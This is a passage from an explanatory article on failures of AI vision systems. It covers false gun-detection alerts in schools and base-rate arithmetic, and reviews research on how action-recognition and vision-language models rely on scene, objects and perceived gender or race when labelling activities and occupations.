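Some indirect evidence suggests that the tube alone wasn't enough. ZeroEyes has worked with the district since 2021, and students presumably carry clarinets past its cameras all the time. If this regularly caused lockdowns, it would be well known. Reviewers may have rejected earlier clarinet alerts without the public hearing of them, so this suggests only that the software and the reviewers rarely both mistake an ordinary clarinet for a gun. Something else in this image probably made the difference. The pose and the costume are the best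 candidates, but they appeared together, so we can't tell from this incident how much each contributed.

In the crisp-packet case, the inspector general's investigators wrote that the perceived threat came from Allen's "hand movement, including its position and angle", and that the system had not detected the packet itself as a threat. They described an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, near the hip or pocket. Allen similarly said of the image police showed him, "It was two hands and one finger out," as quoted in BABL AI's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Student’s Bag of Chips for Weapon*. An Omnilert spokesperson instead said that lighting on the packet and other problems with the image made the packet look like a gun. The district had already said that all alerts are "based on objects, not individuals".

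These explanations can be reconciled. Object detectors typically score a rectangular region, and a rectangle around something small in a person's hand also contains the fingers and any glare. The software could have responded to the combined outline of hand and packet, much as the network in Baker's silhouette experiments recognised objects from part of their contour. The news accounts of the investigation don't describe an experiment that separated the two, such as running the software on the same image with the packet edited out.

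The role of posture is therefore an inference in both cases. The inference is stronger for the clarinet, because the boy's upper body matched a familiar firing position. For the crisp packet, the official finding concerns only the position of one hand near the hip, and the company disputes that finding.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts if guns are rare enough. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a large network of school cameras records 10 million people holding harmless objects and 100 people holding guns. If the software flags 99% of the guns and 0.1% of the harmless objects, it flags 99 guns and 10,000 phones, umbrellas and instruments, so about 99% of its alerts are false.

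The general formula is

$$P(\text{gun} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

where $s$ is the share of guns that the software flags, $f$ is the share of harmless objects that it flags, and $b$ is the base rate, meaning the share of all held objects that are guns. Here $b$ is about 0.00001, which gives a probability of just under 1%. Raising $s$ to a perfect 100% would barely change this. Cutting $f$ to a tenth of its value would raise the probability to about 9%.

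Human review works by cutting the number of false alerts. If reviewers pass on every real gun and reject 95% of the false alerts, the numbers become:

| | Guns | Harmless objects | Share that are guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| On camera | 100 | 10,000,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the software | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Passed on by reviewers | 99 | 500 | 17% |

Reviewers make a large difference in this example, but police would still respond to about five false alarms for every gun. The 95% may also be optimistic. Reviewers see only images the software has already flagged as guns, and some, like the clarinet, will look like guns to people too. If reviewers lean towards "weapon", as Marlow expects, and reject only half the false alerts, about 98% of the alerts they pass on will be false.

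Real figures are scarce. In Baltimore County, Omnilert's software has sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to police, according to the inspector general. This fits the pattern in the example, although an alert that needs no police response isn't necessarily false. ZeroEyes told the Post that its product had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) reports that one district's system identified six real firearms. These counts show that detectors do find guns, but calculating the share of alerts that are correct would also require the number of false alerts. Detectors also miss guns. In January 2025, a student killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, where the detection software missed the gun because the shooter was too far from the cameras.

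Base rates also affect what a confidence score means. The students allege that Omnilert's software was 90% confident the crisp packet was a gun, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. Even if that is correct, fewer than nine in ten such alerts may show guns. A score that is accurate on a test set where half the images contain guns can be far too high outside a school, where almost no objects are guns.

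Alaimo's argument can still hold with five false alarms for every gun, because sending police is worthwhile if the harm they prevent in the one real case outweighs the harm they cause in the other five. He told the Post that school and police officials would want an alert if there were "a fraction of a doubt". A company that does this will send them more doubtful images, so it will miss fewer guns and raise more false alarms. How much harm the false alarms do depends partly on what the responding officers know. The officers at Kenwood were answering a report of a person with a weapon, which sounds much more certain than an unconfirmed image from a detector. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law recommends telling officers when a call began with an AI alert.

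Human review failed differently in the two incidents. In Florida, the company's reviewers wrongly agreed with the software. In Baltimore County, the district's reviewers made the correct decision within two minutes, but the alert had already gone to other people, one of whom acted on it. Better-trained reviewers might have helped in Florida, but not in Baltimore County, where the decision didn't reach the principal in time. To address that problem, the Lawyers' Committee recommends logging cancellations automatically in the dispatch system and having dispatchers check an alert's status before they send anyone.

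### Police body cameras

Police departments also want software to sort through body-camera recordings, which they rarely have time to watch. Researchers at Princeton University and the University of Pennsylvania tested how well general-purpose models do this. Their benchmark, EgoPolice, contains 185 hours of public footage from departments in Illinois, California, Texas and the District of Columbia. Thirty-three students labelled clips lasting one second, ten seconds or one minute, noting whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical attention. These are all activities, so they should normally be visible if the camera has a clear view.

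The team tested 12 models, including GPT 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen 2.5VL and Llama-VID. On one-minute clips, the best were right about 77% of the time and the worst 11%, according to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026). The one-in-four failure rate that the university publicised therefore describes the best models. The four named models had all been available for more than a year by then, so newer ones may do better. The researchers didn't test the specialised products that some police departments already use.

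Olga Russakovsky, who led the work, attributed the errors to training on staged, well-lit video, whereas real body-camera footage is blurry and fast-moving. Action recognisers that use only skeletons similarly do worse on ordinary YouTube clips than on videos of volunteers following instructions. *BodyCam-VQA* (Gupta, Alex and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors at the body-camera maker Axon, also reports that current vision-language models often miss important details in body-camera footage.

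The camera's position probably adds to the difficulty. The camera sits on the officer's chest or shoulder, so it records little of the officer's posture, and the officer's hands often hide what they are holding. A model that has learned what drawing a gun looks like from across a room would have to recognise it from a forearm at the edge of the frame. The study measured only whether the models were right, so it doesn't show whether missing posture caused their mistakes.

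Base rates matter here too, because officers draw their weapons in very little of the footage they record. Jihoon Chung, one of the study's first authors, said that even 95% accuracy would not be enough for such a high-stakes task. If an officer drew a gun in one clip out of 1,000, and a model correctly classified 95% of the clips with a drawn gun and 95% of those without, about 98% of the clips it flagged would be false alarms.

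## The view that scene and objects decide the label

In the school alerts, the software may have given too much weight to how a student was holding something. Many researchers who study video models think the models usually make the opposite mistake, labeling an activity mainly from the scene and the objects in it and largely neglecting what the body is doing. Such a model would label someone sweeping up leaves on a tennis court as "playing tennis". This reliance on backgrounds and objects instead of movement is commonly called *static bias*, and *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) warns that it makes models perform worse in real use.

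### Recognising activities with nobody in view

One way to check this is to hide the people and leave everything else visible. Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) did this in *Mimetics*, using Kinetics, a collection of about 300,000 video clips showing 400 activities. They used a program to find each person in each frame, then painted the rectangle around them grey. They also made the opposite version, with everything outside the rectangles hidden. Their video classifier was a 3D CNN, whose filters slide across time as well as across the picture. They trained it separately on the original clips and on each masked version, and tested each trained classifier on all three.

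| Accuracy (%) | Tested on ordinary clips | Tested with people hidden | Tested with surroundings hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary clips | 74.5 | 38.7 | 45.7 |
| Trained with people hidden | 65.7 | 63.9 | 41.8 |
| Trained with surroundings hidden | 65.8 | 45.7 | 65.3 |

The classifier trained on ordinary clips was right 74.5% of the time, and 38.7% of the time when a grey box covered every person. Random guessing would be right 0.25% of the time. The classifier trained without any visible people was right on 65.7% of ordinary clips. It was more accurate than the first classifier on some activities, such as "driving tractor" (76.6% against 68.1%) and "long jump" (72% against 62%), though some of these gains may be luck because each activity had only about 50 test clips.

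The 65.7% shows that the surroundings in this data contain enough information to name most of the activities. The 38.7% shows how well an ordinarily trained classifier does with the surroundings alone. The same classifier did slightly better, at 45.7%, when it could see only the people, but that score may not come from the body alone, because a rectangle around a skier also contains snow and skis. Similarly, the grey boxes that hide people still show where they are and how they move around the frame, so the surroundings-only test includes some information about them. As with the silhouettes, the test shows that a classifier can often name an activity from one kind of cue, but it doesn't show which kind the classifier uses when both are visible.

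### Mimed actions

A person miming the violin provides the movement without the instrument or the concert hall. Weinzaepfel and Rogez collected 713 online clips of people miming 50 of the Kinetics activities, and kept only mimes that a human observer could recognise. They tested classifiers trained on ordinary Kinetics clips. One used colour video, two used estimated joint positions in two or three dimensions, and another, SIP-Net, used the internal features of a pose-estimation network instead of explicit coordinates.

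| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary Kinetics clips | Mimed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Colour video | 74.5 | 8.6 |
| Joints in two dimensions | 30.7 | 12.6 |
| Joints in three dimensions | 10.6 | 5.8 |
| SIP-Net (pose features) | 32.8 | 14.2 |

The colour classifier was more than twice as accurate as SIP-Net on ordinary clips but less accurate on mimes. Its accuracy was 4.5%, against 12.7% for SIP-Net, on the 584 mimes where neither an object nor the scene indicated the action. Its individual mistakes are also consistent with reliance on scene and objects. It labelled a clip of someone miming the piano on a cloth-covered table "massage back", and one of footballers celebrating a goal by pretending to bowl "shooting goal".

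The size of the missing object made a difference. For activities that normally involve a large object, such as a guitar or an archer's bow, SIP-Net scored 17.5% and the colour classifier 6.7%. For activities with a small object or none, such as brushing teeth, SIP-Net scored 9.0% and the colour classifier 11.2%. On ordinary clips, saliency maps, which mark the regions that most influenced a model's output, mostly highlighted the object in the guitar and archery examples and highlighted the hands and face in the toothbrushing example. So the colour classifier could use the body, but it seems to have done so mostly where the object was too small to help much.

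Context isn't the only reason all these scores are poor. Several Kinetics labels are kinds of eating, which are hard to tell apart without the food. When the researchers trained SIP-Net on only the 50 relevant activities, its accuracy rose to 25.1%. Professional mimes also exaggerate, and SIP-Net recognised 5.4% of their clips, against 17.8% of everyone else's. Using pose data doesn't in itself ensure better accuracy, since the classifier using three-dimensional joints did worse than the one using colour video. SIP-Net avoids the errors of explicit joint estimates, but its features come from pictures of people and may include some of their appearance as well as their pose.

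In *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025) separated movement from background more cleanly. They recorded two actors in a motion-capture studio and transferred the movements to computer-drawn characters, so they could change the background without changing the movement. Their benchmark, MIME, has 86 mimed actions. A basketball shot, for example, appears on a blank background, on a basketball court and in a living room. Models either chose from four answers, where guessing gets 25%, or answered in their own words.

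| Accuracy (%) | Four options: blank | Four options: matching | Four options: misleading | Own words: blank | Own words: matching | Own words: misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.6 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 93.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.3 | 68.6 | 37.2 | 19.8 | 51.2 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 41.9 | 66.3 | 37.2 | 11.6 | 39.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL (7B) | 39.5 | 68.6 | 32.6 | 5.8 | 38.4 | 1.2 |
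| Phi 3.5 | 29.1 | 73.3 | 31.4 | 2.3 | 27.9 | 8.1 |

These figures point to two separate weaknesses. Gemini scored only 52.3% with a blank background, which couldn't mislead it, so it was bad at reading the movement. The 31-point gap between its scores with matching and misleading backgrounds measures how much the scene swayed it. Phi 3.5 is the extreme case. It did barely better than guessing with a blank background but scored 73.3% with a matching one, so it was probably answering from the background most of the time.

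The researchers also asked Gemini to describe each movement and then name it in its own words. On blank backgrounds, 54% of its descriptions were only partly right and 16% were completely wrong. Another 13% were right, but the conclusion was wrong. On misleading backgrounds, the scene misled Gemini in 24% of all its answers. For example, it labelled a climber in front of a concert hall as "conducting an orchestra". A climbing figure presumably has its arms up, so posture and scene may have produced that answer together.

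Animated characters look unlike most training videos, which may have lowered the models' scores. Cho and colleagues found that the same models were almost perfect on real footage of the same activities, but that footage differs in realism as well as context. The comparison between backgrounds avoids this problem because the character is identical in each. The task itself also caused some of the difficulty. After three worked examples, GPT-4o Mini's accuracy in choosing among four options rose from 41.9% to 74.4% on blank backgrounds and from 37.2% to 52.3% on misleading ones, but its answers in its own words did not improve.

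### People in the wrong place

A swap test can do something similar with real footage. Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, used HAT Action Swap, a set of clips in which a person doing activity A appears on a background from activity B, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. (Chung and Russakovsky also worked on the police body-camera benchmark.) They reported two measures:

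$$\text{human accuracy} = \frac{\text{clips labelled } A}{\text{all clips}}, \qquad \text{background error} = \frac{\text{clips labelled } B}{\text{all clips}}$$

The two don't have to add up to 100%, because a model can also give a label that fits neither the person nor the background. The shape bias score would exclude such an answer.

| Model | Labels to choose from | Human accuracy (%) | Background error (%) |
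|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only (video classifier) | 400 | 11.7 | 26.2 |
| CLIP | 400 | 4.3 | 15.1 |
| SigLIP2 | 400 | 4.1 | 20.0 |
| Slow-Only | 5 | 35.8 | 55.4 |
| CLIP | 5 | 29.3 | 53.7 |
| SigLIP2 | 5 | 25.5 | 58.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 5 | 40.3 | 48.8 |
| InternVL3-78B | 5 | 45.7 | 48.4 |

In the five-option test, the models chose from A, B and three random activities. Every model followed the background more often than the person. InternVL3, a vision-language model that accepts video, came closest to an even split. CLIP and SigLIP2 work on single images, so they received only the middle frame of each clip. The lack of movement probably explains part of the difference.

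The results behind this average vary widely by background. When the background came from a weather forecast, CLIP labelled 89% of the clips "presenting weather forecast". The equivalent figure was 75% for "decorating the christmas tree" and zero for "playing clarinet" and "dancing ballet". Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how distinctive each setting is. Nearly every forecast has the same sort of set, whereas people play the clarinet in all kinds of places. Objects probably matter too, since a half-decorated tree would stay in the picture after the person decorating it had gone.

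Increasing InternVL3 from 8 to 78 billion parameters (adjustable weights) raised its accuracy at recognising people's activities by about five points, but the background misled it about as often as before. The improvement came from clips that the smaller model had given one of the three random labels. The share of clips with this error fell from about 11% to 6%.

Showing InternVL3 more frames did help: human accuracy went up and background error went down. That is discouraging for anyone who works with photographs.

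### Telling a model to ignore the background

The easiest remedy is to change the question. Zhou's team tried this on GPT-4o Mini, again with five options. When they asked what action was being performed, human accuracy was 39.1% and background error 51.4%. Telling the model to focus on the person and ignore the surroundings changed these to 40.9% and 47.0%. Telling it to look only at the background gave 35.8% and 53.0%. These figures are close to those for the plain question, so the model may already have been relying mostly on the background. But it still named the person's activity more than a third of the time, so it didn't follow the instruction very well.

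The researchers then had another model, GPT-4.1, write 20 prompts, giving it feedback on how each one scored. With the best prompt, which began "Ignore where the video takes place", human accuracy was 46.7% and background error was still 41.6%. Small changes in wording had surprisingly large effects. All eight prompts that began with "Ignore" or "Disregard" had a human accuracy above 45%, but only two of the other twelve did, even though most of them asked for much the same thing.

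### What a model loses without the background

A more drastic remedy is to take the background away. For this, Zhou and colleagues trained versions of Slow-Only from scratch on 50 of the Kinetics activities. One version received only the cut-out person on black. Another had two branches, one for the full video and one for the cut-out, which merged partway through the network. A third learned a number α between −1 and 1 for how much weight to give the person. If *M* is 1 for pixels on the person and 0 elsewhere, the network multiplied its features by

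$$(1+\alpha)M + (1-\alpha)(1-M)$$

At α = 0, the person and the background count equally. At α = 1, the person counts double and the background is ignored. Finally, the team retrained each version with extra clips that placed people on unrelated backgrounds, which doubled the training data.

| Version | Accuracy on ordinary clips (%) | Human accuracy, swapped clips (%) | Background error, swapped clips (%) | Accuracy on mimes (%) |
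|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full video | 49.9 | 9.6 | 23.4 | 6.9 |
| Person only | 23.5 | 23.3 | 2.1 | 9.5 |
| Two branches | 51.5 | 12.8 | 19.8 | 8.3 |
| Learned weight | 52.0 | 12.8 | 19.6 | 7.9 |
| Full video, extra clips | 46.6 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 10.2 |
| Two branches, extra clips | 43.0 | 23.2 | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| Learned weight, extra clips | 23.9 | 22.5 | 1.9 | 10.1 |

Removing the background raised human accuracy on the swapped clips from 9.62% to 23.34%, but cut accuracy on ordinary clips from 49.93% to 23.46%. The person-only version's two scores are almost equal because ordinary and swapped clips look much the same without their backgrounds. Cutting out the person probably also removes much of what they are holding, so some of the fall in accuracy on ordinary clips comes from missing objects rather than missing scenery. The person-only version was still poor at recognising movement, scoring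 9.5% on mimes, so removing the background did little to teach it that skill.

The two-branch and learned-weight versions did slightly better than the original on every test, including ordinary clips. This suggests that the original network relied too much on the background even when the background matched the activity. But the gain on ordinary clips is only about two percentage points, or roughly 50 of 2,485 test videos, and the two-branch network's extra layers may account for part of its gain.

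Training on the extra clips cut background error much further but lowered ordinary accuracy somewhat. The learned-weight version changed the most, and its scores ended up nearly the same as those of the person-only version, so it had probably learned to ignore the background. These are all modest networks trained on a small dataset, and the researchers caution that the swapped clips are synthetic and may not reflect real-world trends.

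### Newer models

Later models appear to have no published MIME scores, but other tests cover both weaknesses MIME exposed. Newer models read movement better than older ones, though still not as well as people. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* also reports that InternVL3-78B recognised 66.6% of the *Mimetics* clips when given five options, compared with 46.8% for CLIP. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) removed context completely by using pictures that show a body only as points of light. One version of Gemini 2.0 mistook the points for a constellation. Other versions were much better at seeing a body, but rotating the picture by 20 degrees disrupted every model in the comparison, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

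*VideoNet* (2026) tests more recent models on specialised activities in areas such as dance, crafts and medicine. When given one example first, GPT-5.4 answered 75% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 70%. The test doesn't separate movement from context, so the errors could come from either.

The effect of context has been easier to measure. *Learning to Deny* (Abdullah, Azad and Rawat, 2026) tested models on real clips that show the right setting for an activity but not the activity, such as someone near a piano who isn't playing it, or basketball players who dribble and pass but never dunk. Each model chose from 11 descriptions, including the missing activity and "None". Most models chose "None", the correct answer, for only 20% to 35% of these clips. The best, VideoLLaMA3-7B, chose it for 51.5%, although it recognised 96% of activities that did take place.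 People scored 86.6% on the easier question of whether one particular activity was absent.

These models seem to answer wrongly more because one option fits the setting than because they tend to avoid "None". When Abdullah and colleagues gave one of them, Ovis2.5-9B, ordinary clips and took the correct activity off the list, it chose "None" 78.7% of the time. On the clips with a missing activity, where one option fitted the setting, it did so only 34.1% of the time. Removing the option that fitted the setting also brought many models close to their normal accuracy.

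Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MoHallBench*, tested whether such errors are more common when an activity is more strongly associated with a scene or object. They counted how often each activity occurs with each scene and object in a large set of videos, then asked ten models about activities that were absent from a clip. Because models tend to answer yes, the team asked every question in both a positive and a negative form and averaged the results, so a model that always answers yes scores 50%. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 66.2% of the time when the absent activity was unusual for the scene and 48.6% when it was typical. For objects, the figures were 57.3% and 22.9%. All ten models did worse with objects than with scenes.

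But Qwen3-VL's results on the same benchmark don't fit a simple version of this view. Among actions that often accompany an object, the model was much better at rejecting those specific to that object (67.3%) than general ones, such as picking something up, that go with almost anything (30.3%). If objects simply triggered their characteristic activities, the model should have been worse at rejecting the specific actions.

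The other finding comes from a test in which researchers cut off videos of dives before the diver reached the water, then asked whether the diver had gone in. Qwen3-VL was right 80.4% of the time when the clip stopped a tenth of the way through the dive, 27.6% at three tenths, and 5.9% at the halfway point. The setting was presumably much the same throughout, so it can't easily explain a change this large. Instead, the beginning of the movement misled the model into answering that the diver had gone in.

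Most of the models in these two studies are small open ones, and larger commercial models may do better. Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing vs. Believing*, tested models on 400 synthetic scenes that defy common sense, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger. The best commercial models got up to 88% right, compared with about 95% for people, while standard open models did no better than chance. The researchers attribute the errors to patterns in language, which lead the models to choose the more common sentence despite what the picture shows. This could also explain some of the errors that other researchers attribute to the scene. For example, "a man is playing tennis" is a much more common sentence than "a man is sweeping a tennis court", and a model could choose it for that reason alone.

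### When context is fair evidence

A defender of these models can reply that context is good evidence. Most people on a tennis court are playing tennis, and a model that ignored the setting would make more mistakes, as Zhou's person-only network did.

People rely on context too. In *Do Egocentric Video-Language Models Capture Both Hand- and Object-Centric Cues?*, Tateno, Stergiou and colleagues (2026) showed 18 people short kitchen videos filmed from the cook's viewpoint, named the object involved and asked them to pick the right verb from ten. They got 73.6% right on normal clips, 70.5% when software had erased the hands, and 63.9% when it had erased the object. For these actions, the object helped them more than the hands did. By contrast, the study found that models trained only on first-person video depended more on hands than models with broader training did, and sometimes confused actions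 in which the hands look alike, such as kneading dough and picking it up.

The reply is right that using context isn't a mistake in itself. The trouble starts when other evidence ought to change the answer and doesn't. Suppose that of every 100 people a camera records on a tennis court, 90 are playing and 10 are sweeping. If *c* is the court and *m* is the person's movement, the odds should be

$$\frac{P(\text{playing} \mid c, m)}{P(\text{sweeping} \mid c, m)} = \frac{P(\text{playing} \mid c)}{P(\text{sweeping} \mid c)} \times \frac{P(m \mid \text{playing}, c)}{P(m \mid \text{sweeping}, c)}$$

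The court alone gives odds of 9 to 1 that the person is playing. Suppose the person makes short strokes close to the ground, a movement 50 times as common among sweepers as among players. The odds become 9 × 1/50 = 0.18, or a probability of about 15% that the person is playing. A model that answers "playing tennis" for everyone uses the right starting odds but ignores the movement. It will still be right 90% of the time on a benchmark with the same mix of clips.

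If the video is too blurred to show the movement, the second fraction is close to one and "probably playing tennis" is the best available answer. That answer can be wrong elsewhere. At a club where staff sweep the courts every evening, the starting odds that someone on court after closing time is playing rather than sweeping might be 1 to 20. A model that had learned odds of 9 to 1 would mislabel nearly everyone, even though the court looks the same.

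The wording of the question also matters. A model asked what a person is probably doing can reasonably guess from context, but if it is asked whether the person is playing the piano, a piano in the room shows only that they could be. Clips in which the activity is missing are therefore better evidence of a mistake than the swapped clips. People often stand near pianos without playing them, but hardly anyone eats ice cream in the middle of a basketball court, so a model might fail on the swapped clips and still do well in ordinary use.

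The human results also show that a viewer can use context without being misled by it. People did better in the kitchen videos when the object was visible, but a misleading background in MIME barely affected them. The models tested in MIME did better with a helpful background, and most lost accuracy with a misleading one.

All these studies are about activities, where movement can correct a label suggested by the scene, but this often isn't possible with occupations. A surgeon and a visiting student may stand beside an operating table in the same gown and posture. Their movements then give a model no way to tell them apart, and if it labels both "surgeon" from the room, how often it's wrong will depend mostly on how many students visit.

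## The view that gender and other social appearance decide the label

When a surgeon and a student wear the same gown and have the same posture, a model can still tell them apart by age and gender if most surgeons in its training images were older men. It would correctly label a sixty-year-old male surgeon and a twenty-year-old female student, but would mislabel a female surgeon teaching a male student.

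Many researchers who study bias think image models often choose occupation and activity labels based on gender and other social appearance, even when a better cue, such as a stethoscope, is visible. In their view, a label like "nurse" partly describes the person's apparent social identity. Most of the evidence concerns perceived gender, usually divided into only two categories.

### Doctors and nurses

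Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, trained a CNN, already pretrained on ImageNet, to tell doctors from nurses using the top 250 image search results for each job. The network did well on other images from the search engine but scored only 82% on the test set.

To find out why, the team used their own method, Grad-CAM, to make saliency maps, which highlighted faces and hairstyles. The network had labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so the network had only about 17 male nurses to learn from.

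With those proportions, the rule "men are doctors, women are nurses" gets 85.5% of the training images right. On a set of images where half the people in each job are women, it gets 50%. If the test images were close to that balance, a network that scored 82% can't have been using gender alone. It probably also used clothing and equipment, and gender outweighed them for some people.

The team then added images of male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of images per job the same, and retrained the network. It scored 90% on a more balanced test set. The maps now highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and the short sleeves of nurses' uniforms. Both versions correctly labeled one photograph "nurse", but the original network's map highlighted the face and the retrained network's map highlighted the sleeves.

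A highlighted face doesn't prove that the model used gender, since a face region can also contain glasses or a cap. The pattern of mistakes is more convincing, because it matches what we would expect from the skewed data. The improvement after retraining also suggests that the model used gender, although the new images may have differed from the old ones in other ways too, and balancing a dataset doesn't always remove a shortcut.

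### How a skew can grow

A model can also end up with a stronger skew than its training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, called this bias amplification and proposed a way to measure it. One of their datasets was imSitu, a collection of photographs with labels for the activity and for who is performing it. For an activity *o* and a gender *g*, they counted how often the two labels occur together, $c(o,g)$, and computed a bias score:

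$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

For cooking, the score for women was 0.66 in the training set, meaning that 66% of the cooks were women. The team then computed the same score from a trained model's predictions on new photographs, and it was 0.84. Cooking was therefore amplified by 0.18. To get an average, they took each activity's more common gender, subtracted the training score $b^*$ from the predicted score $\tilde{b}$, and averaged over all activities *O*. With *G* as the set of genders, the formula is:

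$$\frac{1}{|O|} \sum_{g} \; \sum_{o:\, b^*(o,g) > 1/|G|} \left[\tilde{b}(o,g) - b^*(o,g)\right]$$

The average amplification for imSitu was 0.050, so cooking is an extreme case. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. The average was higher, 0.072, for activities that were already at least 70% one gender. In a similar test on objects in COCO photographs, the average was 0.036.

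A model can amplify a skew by giving its best guess every time. Suppose 66% of the cooks in a set of photographs are women, but the cook's gender is visible in only half of the photographs. A model that answers "woman" whenever the gender isn't visible makes the likelier guess each time, but it will label 83% of the cooks as women.

In that example, the model infers gender from the activity. The view discussed here concerns the opposite error, inferring the activity from gender. Zhao's measure can't separate the two because the model predicts both labels. If 66 of 100 photographed cooks are women, the score reaches 0.84 when the model recognises all the cooking but labels 18 of the men as women. It also reaches 0.84 when the model gets everyone's gender right but gives 21 of the men some other activity, such as repairing. A man's appearance prevents the model from labelling him as "cooking"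 only in the second case.

The model's exaggeration of gender ratios added almost nothing to its accuracy. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the model's outputs so that these ratios had to stay near those in the training data. On imSitu's test set, this cut the exaggeration by about 40%, while accuracy fell from 24.14% to 24.01%.

### Matching faces to jobs

Separating the two directions requires a test that gives the model a picture of a person and has it supply the job. Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*, used FairFace, a collection of face photographs balanced by race. They wrote a phrase such as "Photo of a dentist" for each of 33 healthcare roles. They had two versions of CLIP and two of OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart, rank the faces by similarity to each phrase, and counted who was in the top 100.

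| Role | Men among the 100 best-matching faces (%, average of four models) |
|---|---|
| Ambulance driver | 91 |
| Psychiatrist | 85.5 |
| Cardiologist | 82.25 |
| Surgeon | 67.75 |
| Dermatologist | 49 |
| Speech therapist | 20.5 |
| Hospital receptionist | 9.5 |
| Nurse | 4.25 |
| Nursing assistant | 1.75 |

Nothing in these photographs identifies anyone as a nurse, so the models must have matched "nurse" to features of women's faces and hair. The results also varied by race. About a third of the top faces for "surgeon" were of people labelled Indian, more than twice the one in seven expected if FairFace's seven groups were equally represented. The study's finding on age is harder to interpret, because a role scores as unbiased only if a third of the faces belong to people under 20.

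The figure for dermatologists looks even only because the four models differ widely. Men made up 78% and 81% of the top faces in two of the models, and 24% and 13% in the other two. Nurses came out overwhelmingly female in all four. So some of these associations hold across the whole family of models, while others depend on the version.

Like the classifiers that received only silhouettes, these models had little other information to use. A ranking also puts some faces at the top even when every match is weak. The audit shows that the models associate jobs with kinds of people, but it does not show that the association would hold if the picture also included a clue to the job, such as a stethoscope.

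### One job, many labels

Official portraits of politicians are closer to ordinary use and still keep most other cues fixed. In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020) submitted portraits of members of the 115th US Congress to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial labelling service. Everyone pictured has the same job, wears business clothes and looks at the camera, usually in front of a plain background.

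After adjusting for age, race and party, the researchers found that women's portraits received 5.3 labels about the body or physical traits, and men's received 1.8. Women's portraits received 3 occupation labels, and men's received 4.7. "Television presenter" was the only occupation that the service gave to women more often than to men. Men more often got "white collar worker", "spokesperson" or "military officer".

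Many of these labels were accurate, so a user who checked each one against its photograph would have found little wrong. The bias was in which accurate labels the service returned. More than half of the women received the label "hairstyle" and hardly any of the men did, although the team found that women were only 1.1 times as likely to have visible hair.

Competing services made cruder mistakes. Amazon's labelled some of the women "girl" or "kid", though nobody in the collection was younger than 34. Microsoft's returned "kitchen" and "cake" for women's portraits that contained neither. The women's appearance seems to have led to the wrong scene, whereas in the studies of video models the scene led to the wrong activity.

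The portraits don't isolate gender completely, because the men wore neckties and the women didn't. A tie alone could easily raise the score for "white collar worker". These services have also changed since 2020, and Google has removed the feature that labelled people as men or women.

### Real photographs and edited ones

In *FACET*, Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) tested whether gender matters when people appear in their usual surroundings. Trained annotators labelled about 50,000 people in 32,000 photographs, using 52 classes that mix occupations with activities, such as "nurse", "gardener" and "skateboarder". They also recorded each person's perceived gender, age group and skin tone. Annotators could add a second class, because someone in scrubs might be a doctor or a nurse.

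The benchmark uses recall, the share of people in a class whom the model labels correctly, and compares it between groups:

$$\text{disparity} = \text{recall}(\text{group 1}) - \text{recall}(\text{group 2})$$

CLIP's recall for nurses was 12.9 points higher when the nurse looked female, and its recall for gardeners was 16.4 points higher when the gardener looked male. Recall was also 13.6 points higher for male craftsmen and 5.2 points higher for female hairdressers. These gaps fit familiar stereotypes, but the second-largest gap, 17 points, favoured female retailers, and CLIP also recognised female climbers 5.1 points more often than male ones.

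The largest gap in recall was for dancers, at 21.7 points in favour of women. CLIP may associate dancing with women, or more of the women in FACET may have been wearing tutus on a stage while more of the men were dancing in ordinary clothes in the street. The men and women in real photographs differ in many ways besides gender, so a gap in recall doesn't show that gender caused it.

Editing a picture avoids this by changing the person's apparent gender and leaving the rest alone. In *GenderBias-VL*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) started with computer-generated pictures of people at work. They used a second program to edit each one on an instruction such as "turn her into a male". After discarding failures, they had 5,924 pairs of images covering 177 occupations. They then asked vision-language models to choose between two similar jobs, such as chief executive and executive secretary, where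 one is done mostly by men in the United States and the other mostly by women.

Call the mostly male job *m* and the mostly female job *f*. For pictures of *m*, the researchers measured how much more probability a model gave the correct answer when the person looked male:

$$\text{bias}(m) = \text{average of } \left[P(m \mid \text{male version}) - P(m \mid \text{female version})\right]$$

They did the same for pictures of *f* and combined the two:

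$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{bias}(m) - \text{bias}(f)\right]$$

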